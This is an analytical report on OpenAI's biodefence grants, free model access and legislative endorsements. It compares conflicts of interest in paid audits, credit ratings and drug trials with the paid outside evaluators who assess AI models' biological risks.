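When Red Queen Bio launched, critics on social media asked whether it would make viruses and whether OpenAI's models would be able to use its equipment. Rajaniemi replied that the company worked with safe model systems and that he was also concerned about AI controlling automated laboratories. Red Queen Bio now says that it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens and never does dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. These promises address the concern about making viruses better than the one about AI using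 the company's equipment.

### What shares cannot pay for

Investors will fund biological defences that a company can sell, such as software, drugs, respirators and air-cleaning equipment, even without an AI developer among them. Perimeter Systems (2026), which runs threat detection at airports and in wastewater systems, raised $60 million and named no AI developer as an investor. It already had government customers in more than ten countries, so it was probably easier to back than Valthos or Red Queen Bio. Still, Lux Capital and Founders Fund might well have financed Valthos without OpenAI. OpenAI's investment probably mattered more to Red Queen Bio, because OpenAI led that round.

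No other frontier developer appears to have announced a similar stake. Google DeepMind began an AI biosecurity programme in July 2026, but Constantin mentions it as a programme, not an investment in a start-up.

Equity investment is poorly suited to work that people want to give away. A company could do the same kind of sequencing as SecureBio, but its investors would expect it to charge for the results, and a poor country might not be able to pay. Equity is also a poor way to fund a safety standard that every laboratory can use for free, or a set of test questions that every developer can run.

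Policy work is even harder to finance through investment, although companies can profit from it. Coller supports a bill by the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. If it passed, companies that sell screening software would gain customers who are legally required to screen. Those companies have some reason to lobby for the bill, but also to prefer a version that suits their product. A nonprofit could argue for the version that catches the most dangerous orders, even if that meant free software for everyone, but investors would earn nothing from that advocacy.

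## Small grants, free model access and policy positions: OpenAI's biodefense programme

OpenAI may one day profit from its shares in Valthos and Red Queen Bio. It also supports biodefence without receiving shares, by making small grants to policy groups, giving vetted scientists free use of a biology model, and endorsing laws. This support can improve its standing with governments and the public.

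In August 2026 OpenAI awarded a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) to study how to share information about AI-related biological threats across borders. If a developer found that its model could help a novice with a difficult step in making a virus, rival developers and several governments would want to know, but the developer might not be sure what it could legally tell them. Hayley Severance, who works on biological policy at NTI, told Scientific American that regulations differ between jurisdictions and that the problem exists between laboratories as well as between countries. NTI will test what the law allows and then design a basic system for sharing. A nonprofit is a sensible choice because developers would be slow to trust a system designed by a rival.

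### A fourteenth of $1 million

NTI's grant is one of 14. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits "across the selected projects". The credits pay for using OpenAI's models from other software. The Korea Times gives the same totals in an article about another grantee, Yonsei University in Seoul. Scientific American, however, reported that each recipient could get up to $1 million in credits, which would make the credits worth as much as $14 million in total.

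If OpenAI split the money equally, NTI got about $71,000 in cash and up to $71,000 in credits. NTI's actual share is not public. The cash would probably pay one policy researcher for the six-month project, with a little left for legal advice. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio was about 240 times as large.

The announcement got a lot of attention for $1 million. OpenAI gave the details first to Semafor, which ran them as an exclusive. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) notes that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. Scientific American then published an article on NTI's grant, and The Korea Times covered Yonsei's. Dividing the money among 14 organisations in several countries can get a company a separate story in each place. OpenAI also mentioned in the announcement that ChatGPT has a billion users, which has little to do with biological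 threats.

OpenAI says it wants the grantees to challenge its assumptions, and its choice of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lends this some support. The institute's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), published in June, examines OpenAI's proposals for federal AI law provision by provision. Two months later, the institute won one of the 14 grants, for work on AI systems that improve themselves. However, the grant also means that a group that checks OpenAI's policy proposals now receives money from OpenAI.

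### What free access costs and what it is worth

The largest part of the programme may involve no cash. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research available only to approved users. On 29 May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which has two tracks. One gives vetted developers of biodefence tools sponsored access and help with launching their products. The other gives selected US and allied government bodies access for public health and biodefence. OpenAI promises sponsorship only for the developers and does not state a price for government access.

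The developers' track is open to universities, nonprofits, small and medium-sized companies and other qualified teams anywhere in the world. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants must explain what they will build, why AI helps, and how they will share the results. OpenAI gives priority to teams with a clear plan for doing so.

A gift of model access can be valued at its list price, its cost to the developer or its worth to the recipient. OpenAI has not published its programme's value or the number of teams it sponsors, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a laboratory asks for work that would cost a paying customer $100,000 and OpenAI spends $40,000 on computing. The gift costs OpenAI that $40,000 plus whatever the laboratory would otherwise have paid. The laboratory might have preferred $30,000 in cash, because it could have hired a technician with it. OpenAI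 could still truthfully describe the gift as worth $100,000. The same gap can arise with any free product that is cheap to supply.

A virologist working on a vaccine could run into the same refusals that SecureBio's testers met with GPT-5.5. If GPT-Rosalind refuses less often, a vetted team may value that more than the discount. One of the first users is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. When OpenAI launched the programme, the coalition was dealing with an outbreak of a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). Even a modest speed-up in the response to that outbreak could save lives.

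Free access also creates future customers. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to build GPT-Rosalind into a system for engineering proteins. Once the system works, switching to a competitor's model would mean retesting it and probably another security review. The laboratory's scientists would also have learned how to phrase questions for GPT-Rosalind and spot its typical mistakes. Many users may therefore stay with the model even if OpenAI later charges full price.

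OpenAI already sells to this market. Buntz lists a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department, deployments at three national laboratories and a deal to distribute its models through Amazon's cloud service for government. In a submission to the White House science office, OpenAI also asked for a national allocation of frontier-model access for researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits. Taxpayers would presumably pay for much of it, and OpenAI would be an obvious choice for researchers who had started on one of its free models.

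The access can still be worthwhile for the people who get it. Software companies have long given free licences to students and scientists, who often did good work with them. But outsiders estimating OpenAI's contribution to biodefence should value the access at roughly what it costs OpenAI, and recognise that some of that cost is marketing.

### A plan without a budget

OpenAI published its biodefense action plan on 4 June, six days after launching Rosalind Biodefense. The plan has five parts: access for trusted defenders, faster medical countermeasures, early warning, better diagnosis and response, and measurement of AI's effect on biological risk. It has no budget or deadlines. OpenAI says people should judge its work by results such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures, but gives no figures that would let them do so.

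Much of the plan describes what governments could do, such as paying for places to test AI tools, strengthening manufacturing and modernising procurement. The advice on procurement is reasonable, because a country that buys slowly would struggle to get respirators in a pandemic, but following it would also make it easier for agencies to buy from OpenAI.

In the plan, OpenAI promises to keep supporting independent evaluations and to keep giving outside biosecurity groups and government institutes access to its models. This is the one commitment in the plan that could hurt the company, because these groups and institutes are the most likely to publish unwelcome findings about the models.

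### Which policy positions would cost OpenAI something

*OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the company endorsing three biosecurity bills on 15 September 2026. All three concern data or measurement.

- The Web of Biological Data Act would have the Energy Department build a single entry point to high-quality biological data, according to NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026). NSCEB is a commission that Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security.
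- The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for making biological data usable in AI models. Some federally funded research would have to meet them (NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026)).
- The SCALE Biology Act would set up a NIST research programme on measurement in engineering biology, as Office of Congresswoman April McClain Delaney's *McClain Delaney's Bipartisan SCALE Biology Act Advances* (2026) explains.

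OpenAI presents these bills as protection against AI-assisted biological weapons. Richard Johnson, who leads its work on reducing national security risks, argues that the data and standards would make it possible to keep measuring how models' abilities and biological risks change (Portfolio, *Új fronton lépett az OpenAI*, 2026, in Hungarian). His argument is reasonable, because it is hard to tell whether a model's advice works if two laboratories measure the same experiment differently.

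But the bills' backers mostly describe them as a way to promote American biotechnology. Axios (2025) described the purpose of an early version of the data bill as giving researchers data to train AI models. OpenAI had asked for much the same thing in its submission to the White House, namely public scientific and health datasets in a form that AI developers can use. The bills may well be good policy, but OpenAI gives up nothing by endorsing them. Better data would help it build better biology models, some of which might also be better at dangerous biology.

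In June, Sam Altman signed an open letter, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter also calls for mandatory record-keeping, to help investigators after an attack. In September, OpenAI endorsed a California bill, AB 1864, that would require screening by DNA sellers and by makers of benchtop machines that produce DNA. Both measures would put the duty on another industry, so OpenAI can support them without spending anything. They could still be very useful to everyone else, because they would close a gap that the Sloan Foundation was already working on by 2013.

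The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill introduced in July, would directly affect OpenAI. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risks, including biological ones. The assessor would report to the government at least every six months. A developer that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, as much as all the cash in the August grants. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

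An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company backed the provision on independent evaluators. The statement did not cover the fines or suspension orders, which would hurt OpenAI much more. But a permanent assessor with access to internal records would still be a real burden, and OpenAI would not control what the assessor told the government.

In April, OpenAI also backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would limit when people can sue AI developers over disasters, including ones in which someone used AI to make a biological weapon. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could apparently qualify. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio counts legal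 pressure among the reasons developers keep safeguards in place, and this bill would weaken that pressure in the worst cases.

| Position | Who would get new duties | Direct effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on lawsuits over disasters | Developers that want the protection would have to publish safety reports | Less legal risk |
| DNA screening | Sellers of DNA and, in California, makers of benchtop machines | None |
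| Three biological data bills | NIST, the Energy Department and some federally funded researchers | Better data for its models |
| Evaluator provision of the FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | Fees, staff time and less control over what the government learns |
| FRONTIER Act's fines and suspension orders | Developers | Possibly very expensive; OpenAI's statement did not cover them |

### Positioning or risk reduction

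Outsiders can't see OpenAI's motives, and its staff probably have several at once. But a company that wanted credit more than it wanted to reduce risk would tend to endorse popular bills late, announce more than it spent, keep the power to withdraw its help, and prefer rules that apply to others.

OpenAI has mostly come late to the legislation it supports. Senators were preparing the data bill by August 2025, and the SCALE Biology Act had cleared a House committee two months before OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI endorsed AB 1864 and three other California bills only after the legislature had passed all four. Its head of global affairs admits in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company had earlier declined to endorse some of them. OpenAI's announcements also came close together at a useful moment. It published its proposals for federal AI law on 2 June, between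 the launch of Rosalind Biodefense and the action plan, in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders.

Lehane says that OpenAI reconsidered because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities. This is plausible, since OpenAI had released the system card for GPT-6 Astra only six days earlier. September was also an awkward time to ask for regulation. Infobae's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) reports that President Trump had just dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax and criticised industry leaders who wanted rules, including Altman. A company that cared only about its standing in Washington might have kept quiet about evaluators and endorsed only the data bills, which are presented as promoting innovation and restrict no developer.

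The grants are small, though a small grant can be enough for a six-month legal study. The action plan's lack of a budget matters more, because laboratories and early-warning systems are expensive. Free model access also can't replace nurses or hospital beds, and Buntz notes that Trump's 2027 budget request would cut $356 million from the federal preparedness and response office and end a programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies.

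OpenAI asks the teams it sponsors to share their results widely, which a company interested only in sales would have little reason to do. However, it keeps the right to narrow or revoke access "as circumstances change". It needs some such power in case a user turns to dangerous work, and it explicitly excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, but the wording would also let it remove a team that had annoyed it. OpenAI could easily fix this by listing the grounds for removal and letting an outsider hear appeals.

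The best evidence of sincerity is Lehane's call for mandatory national rules. He wants common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, and says safety should come before faster progress if the two conflict. He lists laws in California and New York that OpenAI has supported and that put duties on frontier developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller competitors. The claim about smaller competitors is weak, because Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and the FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue across three years. The claim that large developers already do these things is stronger. A law would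 still add something, since a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, but OpenAI has been vaguest about the penalties that would make the law work.

The August grants, the free access and the data bills look like what a company would do to improve its position, even if they also do some good. OpenAI's support for outside evaluators is harder to explain that way. SB 3444 counts against it, and Lehane doesn't mention that bill in his September essay. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by endorsing the FRONTIER Act, including its fines and suspension orders, while the bill's fate is uncertain. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee.

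### How Anthropic compares

Anthropic does some of the same things. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the DNA-screening letter alongside Altman, and the company is joining OpenAI in supplying model credits to the British government's new biosecurity laboratory. Neither would be much more expensive for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and called in an essay for the industry to develop AI more slowly. Portfolio reports that he cited biological dangers as one reason. A slower pace would delay products that Anthropic wants to sell, so the company risks more by taking this position than by supporting better data. But it doesn't clearly put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Three days earlier, Lehane had written that developers need shared standards for when to slow or stop, and Altman quickly backed Amodei's call. Calling for an industry-wide slowdown is also fairly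 safe, because a company gives up little until its rivals agree, and then they give up something too. Anthropic was about two months from selling shares to the public, so it had its own reasons to look responsible, although warning people about its product risked putting off investors.

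## What happened in other industries where the assessed firm pays the assessor

AI developers still choose most of the organisations that test their models, and often pay them, although OpenAI says it supports independent evaluators. Factories, bond issuers and drug companies have long had similar arrangements, and researchers have measured how much the results favour whoever pays. Their work points to four mechanisms. An assessor may be lenient with a client to keep its business. A firm may choose an assessor it expects to be lenient, choose a question that is likely to produce a flattering answer, or publish only the results it likes.

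### Factories that chose their own auditors

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. For each audit, a private firm visited the factory three times, measured the pollution in its air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

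The factory chose the audit firm and negotiated the price. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for an inaccurate report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in Gujarat's two largest cities during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system, which made four changes:

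- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

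The colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. Of the auditors' readings, 29% falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. They tended to report readings slightly below the limit, so that a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

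| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | According to auditors | According to the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants where it had been assigned at random. This is evidence against relying on an assessor's good character.

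Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, this would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, and it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of plants in the year before the experiment.

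The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant under the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes probably also depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can just keep the money, and a randomly assigned auditor still can't afford to take measurements if the fee is too low. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, relative to the others, just as the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that timing, so something else may have contributed. The AI Safety Fund's pooling of developers' money resembles only one of the four changes, and the experiment gives no reason to think that one is enough.

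The regulator later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the experiment, reports that the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and academic rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, factories still pay for their audits, but the cost is now fixed and software assigns the auditors. The case study doesn't cover how accurate audits have been since. It also puts the fall in emissions during the experiment at 28%, a figure that does not appear in the original paper.

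J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* suggests that adapted versions of these reforms would have similar results in other audit markets. The paper itself warns that its findings may not apply to other sectors. That caution seems right for biological testing. A developer would find it harder than a Gujarat factory to shop around for a lenient tester, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model's biological risks, while 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year. But a developer that dislikes the available testers can go without one, because outside testing before release is mostly voluntary. Even in Gujarat, where a factory risked closure for failing to file an audit, about 30% of the plants filed none in a typical year, though some of those had closed or were not eligible.

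The clustering below the limit is also a warning. OpenAI's models passed its threshold on the virology test long ago, so nobody gains much by biasing that score now. The temptation to bias a score is greater where a developer still wants to stay below a threshold, as with xAI's release limit on answers to restricted questions.

### Rating agencies that wanted the next fee

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but agencies switched to charging the borrowers, known as issuers. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's, according to a 2011 summary by Jiang and colleagues.

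*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying S&P and issuers were paying Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's did. Once S&P began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Using Moody's as the benchmark addresses the possibility that S&P's ratings rose because the economy changed that year, since a change in a bond's prospects should have affected both agencies' ratings.

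S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. A fear of losing business explains this better than a general change in S&P's standards does. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

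Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying. Default rates help to show whether ratings are too high. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for firms with more reason to put pressure on the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. These results support two explanations, which may both be true: agencies become reluctant to upset an old client, and clients learn over the years how to get a good rating.

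Both could happen in biological testing. SecureBio has now assessed three of OpenAI's flagship models in a row, and it has good reason to want to assess the next. A developer that has licensed a tester's questions and read several of its reports knows what the tester looks for, and could train a model to do well on those points without making it safer elsewhere. There is no evidence that any developer has done this. If the bond evidence is a guide, bias would be easiest to find in reports on models with weak safeguards, where an honest result hurts the developer most. SecureBio did publish one such result, a poor refusal result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

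Changing who pays does not necessarily remove the bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli 2020, draft) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid a higher yield. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield without holding the extra capital. Funders of biological testing who are not AI developers have preferences too. A foundation set up to prevent pandemics may be more interested in an alarming result than a reassuring one, and a tester who depends on its funding will know that.

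The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), an American think tank, goes further and argues that charging issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even for mortgage securities in the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated products defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years. This shows that the ratings contained real information, but it is weak evidence about whether they were all inflated. If an agency had rated every product two grades too high, the better products would still have defaulted less often.

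### Drug companies that chose the question

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane review of research on how those trials differ from others. Cochrane is an organisation that gathers and assesses medical evidence.

The abstract of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, reports that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked. At that ratio, if 50% of other studies favoured a drug, about 64% of company-sponsored studies would. The conclusions of company-sponsored studies also matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), though this figure is based on only six papers.

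The main estimate has been stable. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for American family doctors, reports that the previous edition's estimate was 1.24, based on 14 papers covering 1,588 studies. But the journal version by Lundh and colleagues relies on searches that ended in 2015, so the estimate may not describe more recent trials well.

A risk ratio of 1.27 doesn't prove that companies corrupted their trials, because sponsors aren't assigned to trials at random. A company that funds its most promising drugs would get more favourable results even if it ran its trials honestly. The ratio also can't show whether any particular trial is biased, and it counts favourable results without measuring how much better they make a drug look. Global Family Doctor's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that nineteen papers examined the size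 of the effect, but they reported their data too differently for the reviewers to combine them.

The review is troubling because standard checks on the quality of a trial did not explain the difference. Those checks cover things like whether researchers assigned patients properly and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. A company can pass all of them and still compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the researchers' list of possible influences includes how a sponsor frames the question, which results it reports and how it words the conclusions.

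The assessed firm's choice of question probably carries over to biological testing better than the other mechanisms, because it affects the findings even when the assessor is completely honest. The settings OpenAI chose for SecureBio's April tests of GPT-5.5 meant that even careful testing could not show how well the full safeguards worked or everything the model knew. The novice laboratory trial likewise could not show how much AI helps experts.

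Selective reporting also occurs in AI assessments. OpenAI reported no refusal results from SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra, and its summary of the GPT-5.5 assessment described the safeguards more favorably than SecureBio's report did, much like a drug paper whose conclusions are more favorable than its data. SecureBio could publish separately in both cases, which many researchers on company trials cannot do as easily.

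Outsiders cannot count the assessments a developer commissioned but never disclosed. Medicine has tried to deal with the same problem through compulsory trial registers, which make it harder to hide a trial that went badly. No such register appears to exist for biological tests of AI models.

### Assessors who gained from being accurate

Some honest auditors stayed in business in Gujarat under the old system, in which factories hired their own auditors. This suggests that clients did not always prefer leniency. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms hired under that system. Fifteen appeared to underreport pollution, but the differences between firms were large. The worst understated it by about 1.5 standard deviations, while the best showed no clear bias.

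The more accurate firms seem to have earned more. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and also charged more for consulting, but with so few firms, most of these differences could be due to chance. The evidence on penalties is stronger. Factories that hired the more accurate firm were about five percentage points less likely to suffer a costly penalty in a given year, compared with an average risk of 23%. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for pollution that the regulator had recorded at each factory before the experiment.

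Their explanation is that relatively clean factories hired reputable auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide. Bond investors also seem to consider an assessor's incentives. Mählmann found that they wanted a lower price for bonds from firms that had long relationships with their rating agency, and that ratings gave them less information about a bond as the relationship got longer.

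Reputation could work similarly in biological testing. A developer that has spent heavily on safeguards gains more from a good report by a tester known to be tough than by one known to be friendly. SecureBio has few competitors and puts its name on its reports, so a visibly soft report could damage its reputation with donors, governments and other developers. But reputation only works if someone can tell good assessors from bad ones. Gujarat's regulator inspected about 80% of the plants itself each year, and its head said the board knew which auditors were good, yet most auditors still underreported. The US government's CAISI could tell good AI testers from bad ones, but the public sees so little of its work that mostly officials would learn which testers to trust.

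### Fewer clients, no outcome to check and no way in without permission

A Gujarati audit team could work for up to 15 factories a year. SecureBio lists only five frontier developers that have cited its tests. Losing one would cost it far more than losing one factory cost an auditor, and the other four might hear about the dispute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside checks of developers' safety practices, notes that an auditor could more easily avoid depending on one client if it also worked for other kinds of company. Government contracts and foundation grants already make SecureBio less dependent on any one developer. Selling more services to the same developers would help less, because SecureBio could then lose even more if one of them left.

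It is also much harder to find out later whether a biological assessment was right. Engineering colleges could recheck a factory within a couple of weeks, and investors eventually learn which bonds defaulted. An assessor who says that a model would not help someone cause a pandemic may be wrong for years without anyone knowing. Outsiders with the same version of the model could still recheck the benchmark scores. OpenAI and SecureBio each ran the virology test on Astra and got scores two points apart, so it is unlikely that either invented its result. There is no similar check on whether SecureBio tested the most dangerous abilities or described them strongly enough.

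Auditors in Gujarat could invent readings because almost nobody repeated their measurements. Any bias in biological testing is more likely to resemble that in the drug trials, where the data were sound but the research questions and conclusions favored the sponsor. It could also be smaller than in Gujarat, though none of these studies show by how much.

Even accurate reports might not change what developers do. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. An American developer with a bad result on a biological risk assessment mainly faces embarrassment, unless Congress passes penalties like those in the FRONTIER Act.

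The biggest difference between these industries and AI is access to the model, which worries Kaufman more than the funding does. S&P could rate an issuer's bonds when investors paid for the ratings, and Gujarat's regulator could send an auditor the factory had not chosen. But a biology tester can get an unreleased model only from its developer, whoever pays the tester's salary.

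## Contract terms and laws meant to protect paid assessors

Testers can't avoid depending on developers for access, but they can refuse some kinds of money and insist on publishing their findings. Several have written rules for doing so. Illinois, California and the European Union have begun to require or regulate outside assessments, though developers will mostly still pick their own assessors.

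### What the testers have promised

The closest thing testers have to a shared rulebook is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the Forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. SecureBio helped write the standard, and METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers*. The testers therefore wrote their own rules, and no outside body appears to check whether they comply.

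SecureBio lists its own practices under the headings of the AEF-1 standard and adds some that go further. Apollo Research published its norms in November 2025. METR describes its funding rules on its website. The table compares the three and gives the heading SecureBio uses for each subject.

| Subject | AEF-1 heading | SecureBio | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for an assessment | Conflicts of interest | Costs only, or nothing | Generally a fair market rate | None, but developers supply free model use |
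| Payment that depends on the result | Conflicts of interest | Refuses it | Refuses it | Does not arise |
| Disclosure of fees | Conflicts of interest | Discloses in every public report whether it received funding | No published rule | Names many of its donors; discloses unresolved conflicts in its reports |
| Control of methods | Analytic autonomy | SecureBio decides | No specific rule, but refuses work that would misrepresent its results | Depends on the access each developer gives |
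| Right to publish | None; SecureBio's own addition | Publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate | Decides project by project how widely to share | Varies; OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post |
| Redaction | Sensitive information | Removes confidential or hazardous material, but never to hide a bad result | Removes sensitive information; no published rule on clients' requests | Varies |
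| Gifts outside a contract | Conflicts of interest | No ban, but no developer may control its research | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to | Refuses money from AI companies and frontier developers' staff |

All three avoid payment that depends on the result. That is the easiest promise to make, because hardly any developer would put such a term in writing. They differ more on publication. SecureBio lists its separate reports among the practices it adopts in addition to AEF-1, so a tester could apparently follow the standard and still leave the developer's summary as the only public account. If that had happened with GPT-5.5, the public would have read only about "stronger guardrails".

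METR's terms vary from job to job, so readers have to check each report to see how much freedom METR had. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before. But it needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A funding disclosure can also omit the most useful number, the amount paid. SecureBio's readers know that OpenAI covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 assessment, but they can't tell whether that meant $50,000 or $500,000. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with AI laboratories among the subjects that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, the lowest of which is public.

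Redaction is particularly difficult in biology because some details are dangerous to publish, and a developer could call an embarrassing result hazardous to keep it out of print. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard that staff at METR and SecureBio helped write, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer give the missing details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in its report. They also ask developers to describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. OpenAI could have used such a description to explain why its account of GPT-5.5's safeguards differed from SecureBio's.

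SecureBio has rules to guard against developers tailoring models to its test. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. It also reports only overall results, so that a developer can't train a model to correct particular answers.

### Market-rate fees against outside gifts

Apollo and SecureBio disagree most sharply about which money from developers is risky to accept. Apollo charges developers a full commercial fee and refuses grants and investments from them. SecureBio charges them no more than its costs, but it accepted the OpenAI Foundation's grant for outbreak detection.

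Apollo argues that evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as assessors in larger industries do, at least until someone develops a better arrangement. A fee also pays for a defined job, and other buyers' prices help show whether it is reasonable. A gift has no such benchmark and can be many times larger than any fee, and the donor can read the recipient's latest reports before deciding whether to give again.

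A market-rate fee can also pay for work that a costs-only fee may not cover. Righetti estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to set up. To recover that over ten paid assessments, SecureBio would need to add $40,000 to each bill. A tester that charges only for the work of each assessment has to get the setup money elsewhere, and in this case part of it came from the developers' pooled fund. Charging less can therefore make a tester more dependent on grants.

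SecureBio's approach also has an advantage, because a tester that makes no profit on an assessment has less to lose when a customer leaves. The advantage is limited because the tester still needs customers' fees to cover its costs, including salaries.

Apollo's rule is stricter as written, but applying it requires knowing the market rate, which is hard to establish because few organisations sell these assessments and their prices are private. If a developer paid $500,000 for work worth $200,000, the other $300,000 would effectively be a gift. Apollo could make its rule much easier to check by publishing its fees.

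The rule also costs Apollo less than it would cost SecureBio. Apollo works on AI systems, which developers will pay it to examine. SecureBio also has a division that sequences wastewater, a public good that hardly anyone will buy, and it restricts the Foundation's money to that division. If SecureBio adopted Apollo's rule and counted the Foundation as part of OpenAI, it would give up that money to protect a different team's reputation. That might still be the right choice for SecureBio, though Apollo hasn't faced the same tradeoff.

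In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares. This exposes it to pressure from investors that SecureBio, as a nonprofit, avoids. Apollo's rule excludes investment from the organisations it evaluates. As written, the rule would still allow investment from a venture fund that also owned shares in OpenAI and so had an interest in OpenAI's success.

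### Developer money that arrives through a pool

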